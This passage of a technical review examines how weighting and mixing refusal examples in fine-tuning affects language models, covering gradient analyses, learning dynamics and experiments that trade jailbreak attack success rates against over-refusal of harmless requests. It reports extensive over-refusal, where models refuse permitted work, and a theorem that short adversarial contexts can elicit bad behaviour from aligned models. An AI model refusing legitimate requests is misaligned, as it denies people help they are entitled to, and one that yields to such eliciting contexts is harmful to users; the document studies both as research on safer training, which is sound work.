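w (p − e_y)

Here p is the list of the model's probabilities for every token, and e_y is a list with a 1 for the example's token and a 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to the gradient. The weight w multiplies the usual SFT update, so the score of the example's token rises in proportion to w times (1 − its probability), and the score of every other token falls in proportion to w times that token's own probability.

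The table shows one step on an example refusal that begins with "Sorry". The starting probabilities are invented. The step size is 1, far larger than in practice, to make the changes visible.

| First token | Kind of answer | Before | After a step with weight 1 | After a step with weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | compliant | 60% | 40% | 6% |
| I | refusal | 25% | 24% | 7% |
| Sorry | refusal | 10% | 30% | 85% |
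| First | compliant | 5% | 6% | 2% |

The total chance of refusing rises from 35% to 54% with a weight of 1 and to 92% with a weight of 3. But the step also lowers the chance of "I", even though "I" can open a good refusal, because the loss penalizes probability on every token other than "Sorry". Extra weight makes this side effect much stronger. Three separate steps with a weight of 1 would bring "Sorry" to about 69%, compared with 85% for one step with a weight of 3.

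The same gradient explains why training stops where the earlier formula predicts. Suppose refusing is a single token with probability p in the example of 100 identical requests. The refusals push that token's score up with a total strength of 30w(1 − p), and the compliant answers push it down with a total strength of 70p. These strengths are equal when p = 30w / (30w + 70).

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a non-negative weight w can strengthen, weaken or cancel the push towards the example's token, but cannot reverse it. This holds for DFT and every other method that multiplies the loss by a non-negative number. If the dataset contains fraud advice, a low weight slows the learning of it and a weight of zero removes its direct effect, but neither teaches the model to avoid it. The paper limits this result to the direct effect on one token's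 scores. Training on other examples can still lower the probability of the fraud advice through the shared parameters.

Their own method does allow reversal, but only after ordinary SFT has finished. They freeze the change SFT made to the model, then train small components that multiply this change by a factor that can be negative or greater than one. On three models, average scores on mathematics tests were 5.03, 6.08 and 1.91 points higher than with DFT. However, the factors are set to make the model's predictions less spread out, which helps only if the model is already more likely to give the right answer. If the model is already likely to comply with an embezzlement request, the same procedure could make it more likely to do so.

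### How training on one request changes answers to others

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives an equation for how a training step on prompt x, with example answer y, changes the log-probabilities of answers to another prompt x′:

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

η is the learning rate. G is the gap between the model's prediction and the example, p − e_y, so a weight w simply multiplies it. K measures how similar the two prompts are from the model's point of view, meaning how much a parameter change that shifts the scores for x also shifts the scores for x′. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities for x′ still add up to one.

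Ren illustrates K with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike, but it has almost no effect on how the network reads a 0.

Refusals can spread in the same way. The next table treats refusing and complying as two tokens, reduces K to a single number and again uses a step size of 1. The similarities and starting probabilities are invented. The training example is a refusal of the embezzlement request.

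| Request | Similarity to the training request | Chance of refusing before | After weight 1 | After weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The embezzlement request itself | 1 | 5% | 26% | 94% |
| A paraphrase of it | 0.8 | 5% | 19% | 83% |
| An auditor asks how to detect embezzlement | 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 26% |
| A request for a soup recipe | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The weight multiplies both the wanted effect, that the model refuses the paraphrase, and the unwanted one, that it refuses the auditor. A smaller weight on the refusals would therefore weaken both. Including helpful answers to auditors' questions in the dataset would instead counteract the unwanted effect on those requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren's equation to this problem of over-refusal, but only to the first token of the answer, because the influence between whole answers is much harder to compute.

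The equation is an approximation that holds for small steps. The neglected part grows with the square of the step, so tripling the weight makes the error about nine times as large. Most of Ren's conclusions also assume that the ranking of similarities stays roughly the same during training. In the digit experiment it did so for most of the run, though not in the first epochs. (An epoch is one full pass over the training data.)

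To test the theory on language models, Ren fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers from datasets of human and AI preferences. For 500 of the prompts, he tracked the probabilities of 14 kinds of response. The probability of the example answer rose throughout training. The probability of rewordings of it rose at first and later fell, while that of ungrammatical text fell from the start.

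Ren explains the rise and fall in the rewordings' probability by two opposing effects. Their similarity to the example raises their probability, while the rule that all probabilities must add up to one lowers it. As the model approaches certainty about the example, the gap G shrinks and the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it. For a developer who upweights refusals, the fall is an early warning of the lookup table described above. Training can keep lowering the loss on the example refusals while making other good refusals less likely.

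Early in training, the model gave more probability to many responses that resembled the example, largely regardless of how well aligned they were. Ren suggests that this is one reason SFT alone is not enough for alignment. The model also became steadily more likely to answer one training prompt with the example answer to another. Ren hypothesizes that this causes some false statements by language models, in which a phrase that was right in one context turns up in another. The analogous failure for refusals would be answering an unrelated question with a stock refusal.

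### Penalties on bad answers

Since positive weights cannot push the model away from a bad answer, a developer might try a negative weight, which reverses the step. The bad token's score goes down, and the scores of the other tokens go up in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable of them gains the most.

With the earlier starting probabilities, a penalty on the rare compliant opening "First" has this result after one step of size 1:

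| First token | Kind of answer | Before | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | compliant | 60% | 71% |
| I | refusal | 25% | 21% |
| Sorry | refusal | 10% | 7% |
| First | compliant | 5% | 1% |

The penalty lowers the chance of "First", but it also cuts the total chance of refusing from 35% to 28%. "Start" gains far more than "First" loses. Ren calls this the squeezing effect, because the penalty squeezes probability out of nearly all answers and into the one that was already most likely. The effect is harmless or even useful if that answer is a refusal, but it makes the model worse if the answer is fraud advice or meaningless repetition.

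A penalty on "Start" itself would work as intended. One step would reduce its probability from 60% to 45% and raise the total chance of refusing to 49%. Penalties are dangerous when they apply to answers the model hardly ever gives. A positive weight also limits itself, because its push, 1 − p, shrinks to zero as the example's token approaches certainty. The push on a penalised token has the same size, 1 − p, but it approaches its maximum as the token becomes rarer, so the penalty has no built-in stopping point.

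DPO, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, partly limits its own pushes as the model learns to favor the preferred answer. Ren shows that it multiplies both pushes by γ(1 − a), where a is the value of σ in the DPO loss. At the start of training, a is 0.5. In the earlier example, where training had doubled the probability of the refusal and halved that of the fraud advice, a is 0.8, so both pushes are at 40% of their initial strength. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, finds that this reduction is often too small for "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers very unlikely. It attributes the squeezing effect to the excessive push from these answers, not to an inherent flaw in preference training.

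Positive weighting therefore has an advantage in safety work. On the prompt being trained, its direct effect is to lower the scores of competing answers, the most likely ones most, so it never raises a bad answer's score because that answer is common. It can, however, make a model too certain of particular refusals.

### Why weights can lose their effect

If every prompt in the dataset is different and has exactly one answer, that answer makes up all the data for its prompt. The formula for the end point then gives it a final probability of w / w, which is 1 for any positive weight. A model that fits every example therefore assigns the same probabilities to the training answers whether the weight is 1 or 100. The weights could still affect how the model treats new cases, but experiments with classifiers suggest that even this effect fades.

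In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect.

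The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test image. Networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts before comparing the weights, which removes some noise. Still, they found no sign that a 256-fold weight changed the labels more than a different random start did.

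They repeated the test with BERT, a language model from Google, which they fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded here too, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

A short calculation shows why the weights fade. Let m be the margin of an example, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other. Once the network classifies the example well, its loss is close to exp(−m), and multiplying by a weight gives

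w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5, which is a large change when margins are around 10. But a network that classifies every example correctly can always lower the loss further by scaling up all its scores, so the margins keep growing. A shift of 5.5 hardly matters once the margin is 1,000. The result eventually depends on which examples lie closest to the boundary between the classes. Copying examples does not move them, so the effect of copies should fade as well.

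Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for simple models. They consider a linear classifier and data that a straight boundary can separate. Training then approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, whatever the weights. Up to a constant factor, the remaining distance after t steps is at most

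(log n + KL(s ‖ w) + M) / (m* log t)

Here n is the number of examples, M is a limit on the size of the weights, m* is the largest margin that any boundary can achieve, and s describes how much each example helps determine the final boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not the boundary itself. Because the denominator contains log t, going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only halves the bound. Weights can therefore affect the model for a very long time in practice, even if they have no effect in the limit.

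The bound is smallest when w matches s, so the most useful weights favour examples near the boundary, which are the hardest to classify. DFT does the opposite by giving the least weight to the least probable tokens. Xu and colleagues extend the main result to neural networks under stronger assumptions, including that the network has no bias terms (constants added to its internal signals) and eventually separates the data. In a small experiment, they also found that weights learned by a second model from the same training loss drifted towards a common constant. SEAL avoids this problem because it evaluates its weights on a separate set of trusted examples.

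Anything that stops the margins from growing can preserve the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout did not restore it; this method switches off random parts of the network during training but does not limit the size of the parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they could not fully explain. They were uneasy that the influence of a weight depends on an unrelated setting such as the strength of the L2 penalty. By contrast, when they deleted part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

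Stopping early is another way to keep the effect. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains how this works in a simplified network with some common classes and some rare ones, where each common class has R times as many examples. In ordinary training, the network takes √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones, or ten times as long if R is 100. If the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency, the slowest distinction takes at most about 1.41 times as long to learn as the fastest, however large R is. Training ends at the same solution with or without the weights.

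A real network behaved similarly on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, it distinguished the common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it was making balanced progress on all four by step 70. If aligned examples are the rare class, weighting makes the model learn from them earlier, and a developer who stops early benefits before the difference between weighted and ordinary training disappears. The mathematical model uses a simpler loss than SFT and describes only the training examples, so it does not predict how a model will respond to new requests.

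### Which language-model datasets behave this way

None of these experiments used a model that generates answers, so applying their results to refusals is an inference. The main question is whether the dataset contains conflicting answers to the same prompt.

If 100 identical requests have 30 refusals and 70 compliant answers, no model can give every answer a probability of one, so the weights determine the final probabilities however long training lasts. Xu and colleagues prove a comparable result for linear classifiers, where the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that no boundary can separate.

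If the 100 requests instead all differ and each has one answer, as in the earlier example with 40 refusals and 60 compliant answers, a large model can memorise the answer to each request. The effect of the weights should then be larger early in training and fade later, and tripling the weight on the refusals would not guarantee any particular refusal rate on new requests.

Many real datasets probably fall between these cases, with requests that mean the same thing but have different wordings and inconsistent answers. A model with enough capacity can treat each wording as a separate case, even where a person would see a conflict. In the closest parallel, Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the cat and dog images, so that similar images had contradictory labels. The weights still had little effect in the end because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

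The effect of the weights is less likely to fade completely in ordinary SFT. Developers usually make only a few passes over the data, far fewer than the 100 that BERT needed. Many also add a KL penalty of fixed strength, which lets a heavier weight keep making a difference however long training lasts.

### Behaviour that is rare but not impossible

Even where weights keep their full effect, they leave some probability on the unwanted behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether a small probability is safe. Their framework, Behaviour Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour and describes the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

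P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the bad component before the model has read anything. After the model reads some text, its behaviour depends on which component was more likely to have produced it. If each sentence is, on average, e^β times as likely under the bad component as under the good one, then each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e^β. Even if α is tiny, the bad component's share can therefore grow quickly in a context that fits P₋ much better than P₊.

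The main theorem states that some context exists that brings the model's expected score to within ε of the bad component's guaranteed level, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With β at 2 and ε at 0.1, the bound on length is about 5.3 sentences when α is one in a thousand and about 8.8 when α is one in a million, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 3.5 sentences. If a heavier weight on refusals reduced α in proportion and changed nothing else, multiplying the weight by ten would add about 1.2 sentences. Drawing 100 answers and keeping the best also raises the bound only slightly, by log 100 / β, or about 2.3 sentences.

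The theorem is sound, but its assumptions are demanding. A model's output can always be split mathematically into a good and a bad component, but the theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad in every context. That component must also remain distinguishable from the good one by at least β per sentence, however long the text becomes.

A model can sometimes misbehave without meeting these conditions. Suppose a model gives fraud advice once in a thousand conversations but has a 50% chance of correcting itself after every bad sentence, whatever came before. The probability of ten bad sentences in a row is then about one in 500,000, and it halves with each further sentence. Because this probability shrinks towards zero, the model cannot contain a component with a fixed share α that produces bad sentences indefinitely, so the theorem does not apply, even though bad behaviour always remains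 possible. Training a model to recover after a bad start could therefore matter more than making the bad start slightly rarer.

The result also concerns the worst case. It guarantees that a suitable context exists but does not estimate how often ordinary users would produce one. It applies only to the model itself, without an outside filter or monitor, and does not cover further training. Separate work on shallow alignment and on elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to its earlier behaviour, studies the effects of further training.

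Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. No one can extract the true components of a language model, so they used a version fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. For agreeableness, one of the two traits they studied, the chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences of unfavourable context, close to the three they estimated from the theory. Standard instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The result supports treating the model as a mixture, but it comes from one family of models, and the traits they studied are quite different from refusing to help with a crime.

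They also estimated β for the pretrained model, before any alignment training, and found it about five times smaller than for the chat model. This suggests that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which shortens the context needed to bring it back, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. If it is right, the drawback could be large, because in the term log(1/α) / β, a fivefold increase in β would cancel the benefit of reducing α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

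## Experiments on how much aligned data to use

In theory, putting more weight on refusals makes a model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones that resemble them. The size of each effect has to be measured experimentally, so researchers fine-tune a model on different amounts of safety data, meaning aligned examples about harmful requests. Most add new examples instead of multiplying the loss on old ones. In the running case, adding 40 refusals would have about as much influence as doubling the weight on the first 40, but would also cover new requests.

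### Measuring harmful answers and over-refusal

Studies usually measure harmful answers by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. A second language model normally judges the answers. Some studies instead count how many harmful requests the model refuses, which is simpler but less exact. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had people read 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful request. Only 25 were harmful, while nine were partial or leaky refusals, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe.

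Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Many studies measure it with XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that look dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" XSTest deliberately collects difficult cases, so a model that refuses 20% of them should refuse a smaller share of everyday requests.

Either measure is misleading on its own, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Judges also make mistakes. The main judge in the Arabic study agreed with the human verdict on 88.7% of 300 answers. On a balanced part of that sample, the over-refusal rate was 16.7% according to the judge and 23.3% according to the human labels. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore come from the judge's errors.

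### Early evidence from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples began as questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of which were refusals.

Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the data). Scores on general tests hardly changed. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the data, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe XSTest requests. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data contained too few harmless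 requests that look harmful.

Both the number of examples and their wording mattered. Models that had learned to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" still complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples worded as instructions.

### Training on refusals alone

Zbib and colleagues tested the extreme case of a dataset containing only refusals. They used five instruction-tuned models that can handle Arabic, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The test set had 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless human-written prompts. Each training step used 32 examples. The table shows two of the five models.

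| Training steps | Llama 3 8B: harmful refused | Llama 3 8B: harmless refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 10.4% | 70.0% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 26.5% | 74.2% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 65.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 85.4% |

After 320 examples, Llama refused practically everything. ALLaM and Fanar, two models built for Arabic, reached that point just as fast, and a smaller Qwen model passed 80% over-refusal by step 30. This happens because every request in such a dataset should be refused, so refusing everything gives the lowest loss.

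Early in training, Llama at step 5 and Qwen at step 10 had about the same balance that the best mixed datasets later gave them. Llama refused 92.8% of harmful prompts and 22.0% of harmless ones, and Qwen refused 92.4% and 18.6%. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern at step 15. For these three models, the helpful examples in the mixture seem to have done more to prevent blanket refusal than to sharpen the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Without them, a developer would have to stop training within a window of about five steps.

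### Mixing in helpful answers

Zbib and colleagues then combined refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests. Each cell of the table lists the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | Before | 5% refusals in the data | 30% refusals in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% / 19.4% | 92.4% / 17.7% | 94.7% / 28.1% |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7% / 28.8% | 79.0% / 8.6% | 88.2% / 14.9% (at 25%) |
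| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% / 10.6% | 93.5% / 26.1% | 95.5% / 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1% / 9.5% | 92.0% / 22.6% | 96.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% / 8.3% | 92.0% / 18.8% | 96.0% / 30.6% |

Raising the share of refusals in Llama's training mixture from 5% to 30% increased its refusal rate by two points on harmful prompts and ten points on harmless ones. Fanar refused many harmless prompts before this training, so every mixture made it refuse fewer of them, and it needed about 20% refusals to get near a 90% refusal rate on harmful prompts. Moving the target from 90% to 95% increased over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 points in the other four models, and no Fanar mixture reached 95%.

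These runs do not isolate the effect of the share, because the amount of training also varied. With 30% refusals, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200, a larger change than the difference between the two mixtures in the table. Over-refusal also ranged from 12.2% to 23.2% across four ALLaM runs with nominally the same data, 20% of it refusals. These runs differed only in the order of the data file, which the training program reshuffled anyway.

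The training refusals were all in Modern Standard Arabic, and the balance shifted when users wrote differently. The selected mixtures made all five models refuse a larger share of harmful prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, but none refused as many as 90% and three refused fewer than 55%.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, ran a more controlled experiment on a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers in every mixture and varied the share of general instruction data from 10% to 60%, training once at each of six levels.

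Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at the lowest level of general data to 8.8% at 40% and 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request at levels up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher levels. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%. The large drop in over-refusal is probably real, but the best level is uncertain. With only 34 harmless test requests, the rise from 5.9% to 11.8% is a change from two refusals to four, and with 16 harmful ones, 87.5% means the model failed to refuse two. Training also took longer with more general data, because the number of refusal examples stayed the same while the dataset grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500.

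An earlier comparison in the same project suggests that the kind of helpful example matters too. Two versions of the model were trained on the same refusals and nearly the same share of general data, about 48%. The second had 280 helpful answers instead of 145, with extra copies of answers to questions about personal crises, such as how to help a friend, which the first version had wrongly refused. The copies upweighted examples of when to help. Over-refusal fell from 23.5% to 11.8% on the same small test. On larger tests, the second version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

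Preference training had failed earlier. In one of three attempts with DPO, the previous generation of the model learned to distinguish preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

### Why the best share differs between models

Refusals make up about half of the examples at the recommended setting for Manacá. Zbib and colleagues selected mixtures with 5% refusals for four models and 20% for Fanar. Bianchi and colleagues got most of the benefit with 2% to 5%. Using the Manacá ratio for Llama 3 would probably make it refuse a large share of harmless requests, since 30% refusals already led to 35.9% over-refusal.

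The models' starting points explain some of the difference. Before its safety training, Manacá refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests, whereas the five Arabic-capable models already refused 70% to 86%. Manacá had also learned to follow instructions from 291,223 other examples, so the general data in the safety mixture only had to preserve that ability. The 2023 LLaMA models had to learn to follow instructions from the same dataset that taught them to refuse.

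Such a scan can therefore show how harmful answers trade off against over-refusal for one model on one dataset, and roughly where the drawbacks start to grow, but it can't determine the right ratio for another model. Zbib and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend that developers first decide how much over-refusal is acceptable, then try several mixtures, and repeat the best ones with different random seeds and in every form of the language that users write.

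### Harmless requests that look harmful

General instructions teach a model to answer ordinary requests, but they teach it little about harmless requests that sound harmful, such as an auditor asking how to detect embezzlement. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested examples aimed at such cases in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*.

The first step was to find requests that a model handles unreliably. Llama 3 8B answered 5,000 harmful requests, disguised by devices such as role-play, 64 times each, and three judges voted on whether each answer was harmful. The model gave both harmful and safe answers to 2,388 of the requests, and one of its own safe answers to each became the training target. One version of the model trained on the hardest half of these requests and another on a random half. Two more versions trained on the same two halves, but alternated each example with a harmless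 request written in the style of a jailbreak and paired with a helpful answer.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Over-refusal, jailbreak-style requests | Over-refusal, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

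Training on safety examples alone made the model refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. Training on plain harmless requests for the same number of steps raised over-refusal on jailbreak-style requests only to 32.4%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the larger increase from safety examples. Adding harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks reversed much of this over-refusal but also lost part of the safety gain. On a second set of jailbreaks, the mixed random version had an attack success rate of 4.4%, slightly worse than the untrained model's 3.2%.

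A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern with more over-refusal, still refusing 52% to 72% of the jailbreak-style harmless requests after mixed training. Every mixed version gave more harmful answers than its unmixed counterpart, although Gupta and colleagues call the mixed versions strictly better trade-offs. Which version is preferable depends on how a developer weighs harmful answers against over-refusal. The choice of requests also depends on this, because in the mixed versions the hardest requests gave more protection than random ones but also more over-refusal on jailbreak-style requests.

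In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found an even steeper trade-off with a narrow aim. They wanted the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. After training on refusals of about 40,000 manipulative requests, the model refused 84.75% of such requests, up from 9.47%. It also became safer on subjects absent from the training data, and its share of unsafe answers across three broad tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

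Over-refusal on XSTest also rose from 2% to 74% in the same model, so much of what spread from the narrow training was a general tendency to refuse, as one would expect if training on one prompt shifts the answers to every prompt the model treats as similar. Safety on those tests does not require this much over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues cite the published results of ThinkSafe, a method that trains the same model on refusals of general harmful requests. Its unsafe answers on the three tests average 5.6%, with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest.

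Two changes to the data reduced over-refusal. The first was to have Qwen3-8B itself, rather than another model, write the helpful answers that López-Ávila and colleagues added to the mixture. Over-refusal on XSTest was then 5.2% instead of 15.2%. The second was to add pairs of requests on the same political subject, one to refuse and one to answer. On new pairs, the model then wrongly refused 4.16% of the harmless requests instead of 32.94%, while its refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The datasets also differed somewhat in other respects, so the pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

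### When safety examples make a model less safe

In the experiments so far, more safety data meant fewer harmful answers, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found cases where adding it increased harmful answers. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the average attack success rate over the seven tasks. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets, and "selected" means that DataRx chose the examples.

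| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Selected, from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Random, from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Selected, from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Roughly 70 to 100 random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Safety datasets can include examples without refusals, and if an example shows any other response to a harmful request, SFT on it makes the model less likely to refuse similar requests.

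Other results in the same study fit this explanation. A simpler method, which kept only BeaverTails examples where a harmful request meets a refusal and spread them evenly over types of harm, lowered Llama's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%, about two thirds of DataRx's improvement. With Aegis, choosing the longest answers raised Llama's rate from 7.5% to 53.7%, perhaps because a long answer to a harmful request is seldom a plain refusal. Noise does not fully explain the results, however, since even the filtered refusals from BeaverTails left Llama less safe than using no safety examples.

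Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data during training on school mathematics. With random BeaverTails examples, a larger share made the models less safe. With Aegis, a small share made them much safer, but a larger share sometimes raised the attack success rate again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm and that the models over-fitted to those, though they did not test this directly. Where safety improved, over-refusal generally rose.

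DataRx selects examples that demonstrate what the model lacks. It averages the model's internal activity separately over 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points. For each candidate example, it then measures how much closer the example's answer is to the refusal point than the model's own answer to the same request is. A large difference means that the example's answer is a refusal where the model would comply.

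A simpler test by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea. They paired every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the requests differed. Training on requests that the model had previously answered unsafely gave lower attack success rates than training on those it already refused. Gupta and colleagues found a similar advantage for hard requests in their mixed datasets, but their models also over-refused more.

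### Choosing better examples or adding more

If the right examples are much more effective, a developer might need far fewer of them. SEAL uses a second round of optimisation to learn which examples to keep. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) applied a rule that takes less computation to the data of Bianchi and colleagues, keeping only refusals of harmful requests and drawing equally from each category of harm. They then added different numbers of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each mixture. Without safety examples, the attack success rate was about 58%.

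| Safety examples added | Attack success rate, random | Attack success rate, selected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most at 100 and 150 examples, by about seven points. Quantity still mattered more, since 250 random examples did better than 150 selected ones. Judging from the table, selection at those two sizes helped about as much as adding roughly 30 to 55 random examples. By 500 examples, the advantage was less than a point, within the variation between repeated runs. The main reason to prefer a small selected set is that Pham and colleagues saw over-refusal rise as they added examples. Selection helped more with BeaverTails because random samples from it did harm, while the data of Bianchi and colleagues were already fairly clean.

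Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, selected examples for variety. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as biological weapons or financial fraud. A program identified the features that are active more often in safety data than in general text, then repeatedly picked the request that added the most new features per word. Dividing by length prevents long requests from being picked just because they touch on more subjects.

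The final dataset has 1,200 harmful requests chosen in this way and 1,200 harmless look-alikes. To produce each look-alike, a language model rewrote a harmless request until a safety classifier flagged it, and the same model, acting separately as a judge, checked that the request was still harmless. The next table compares Llama 3.1 models trained on this dataset and on two larger ones. The rates are averages over six sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

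| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected requests and look-alikes | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random subset | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random subset | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

The comparison with TRIDENT-Edge is weak evidence about selection. That dataset has no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is probably why models trained on it give fewer unsafe answers but refuse far more harmless requests. The comparison does show that quantity can matter little, since using eight times as many examples changed the rates of unsafe answers and refusals by three points or less. WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because, like the small dataset, it includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The small dataset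 did better than WildJailbreak on both measures with less than a hundredth as many examples.

Li and colleagues also built a version of their dataset using a language model instead of the frequency comparison to identify which features concern safety. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same, but over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. With Qwen3.5-9B as the base model, the same change raised over-refusal only from 15.9% to 18.8%, so the benefit of a selection rule also depends on the model.

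## Experiments on repeated training and over-fitting

A developer who has only 40 good refusals can train on them many times, either by copying them within the dataset or by making several passes over the whole dataset. The repetitions multiply, so with three copies of each refusal and three passes, the model trains on each refusal nine times.

Such repetition can have three effects that people call over-fitting. The model may memorise the examples, so that it predicts them almost token for token. Its loss may rise on held-out examples, which come from the same source but are not used in training. Or it may behave worse on new requests. Memorisation and rising held-out loss often occur together, but neither necessarily makes the model behave worse.

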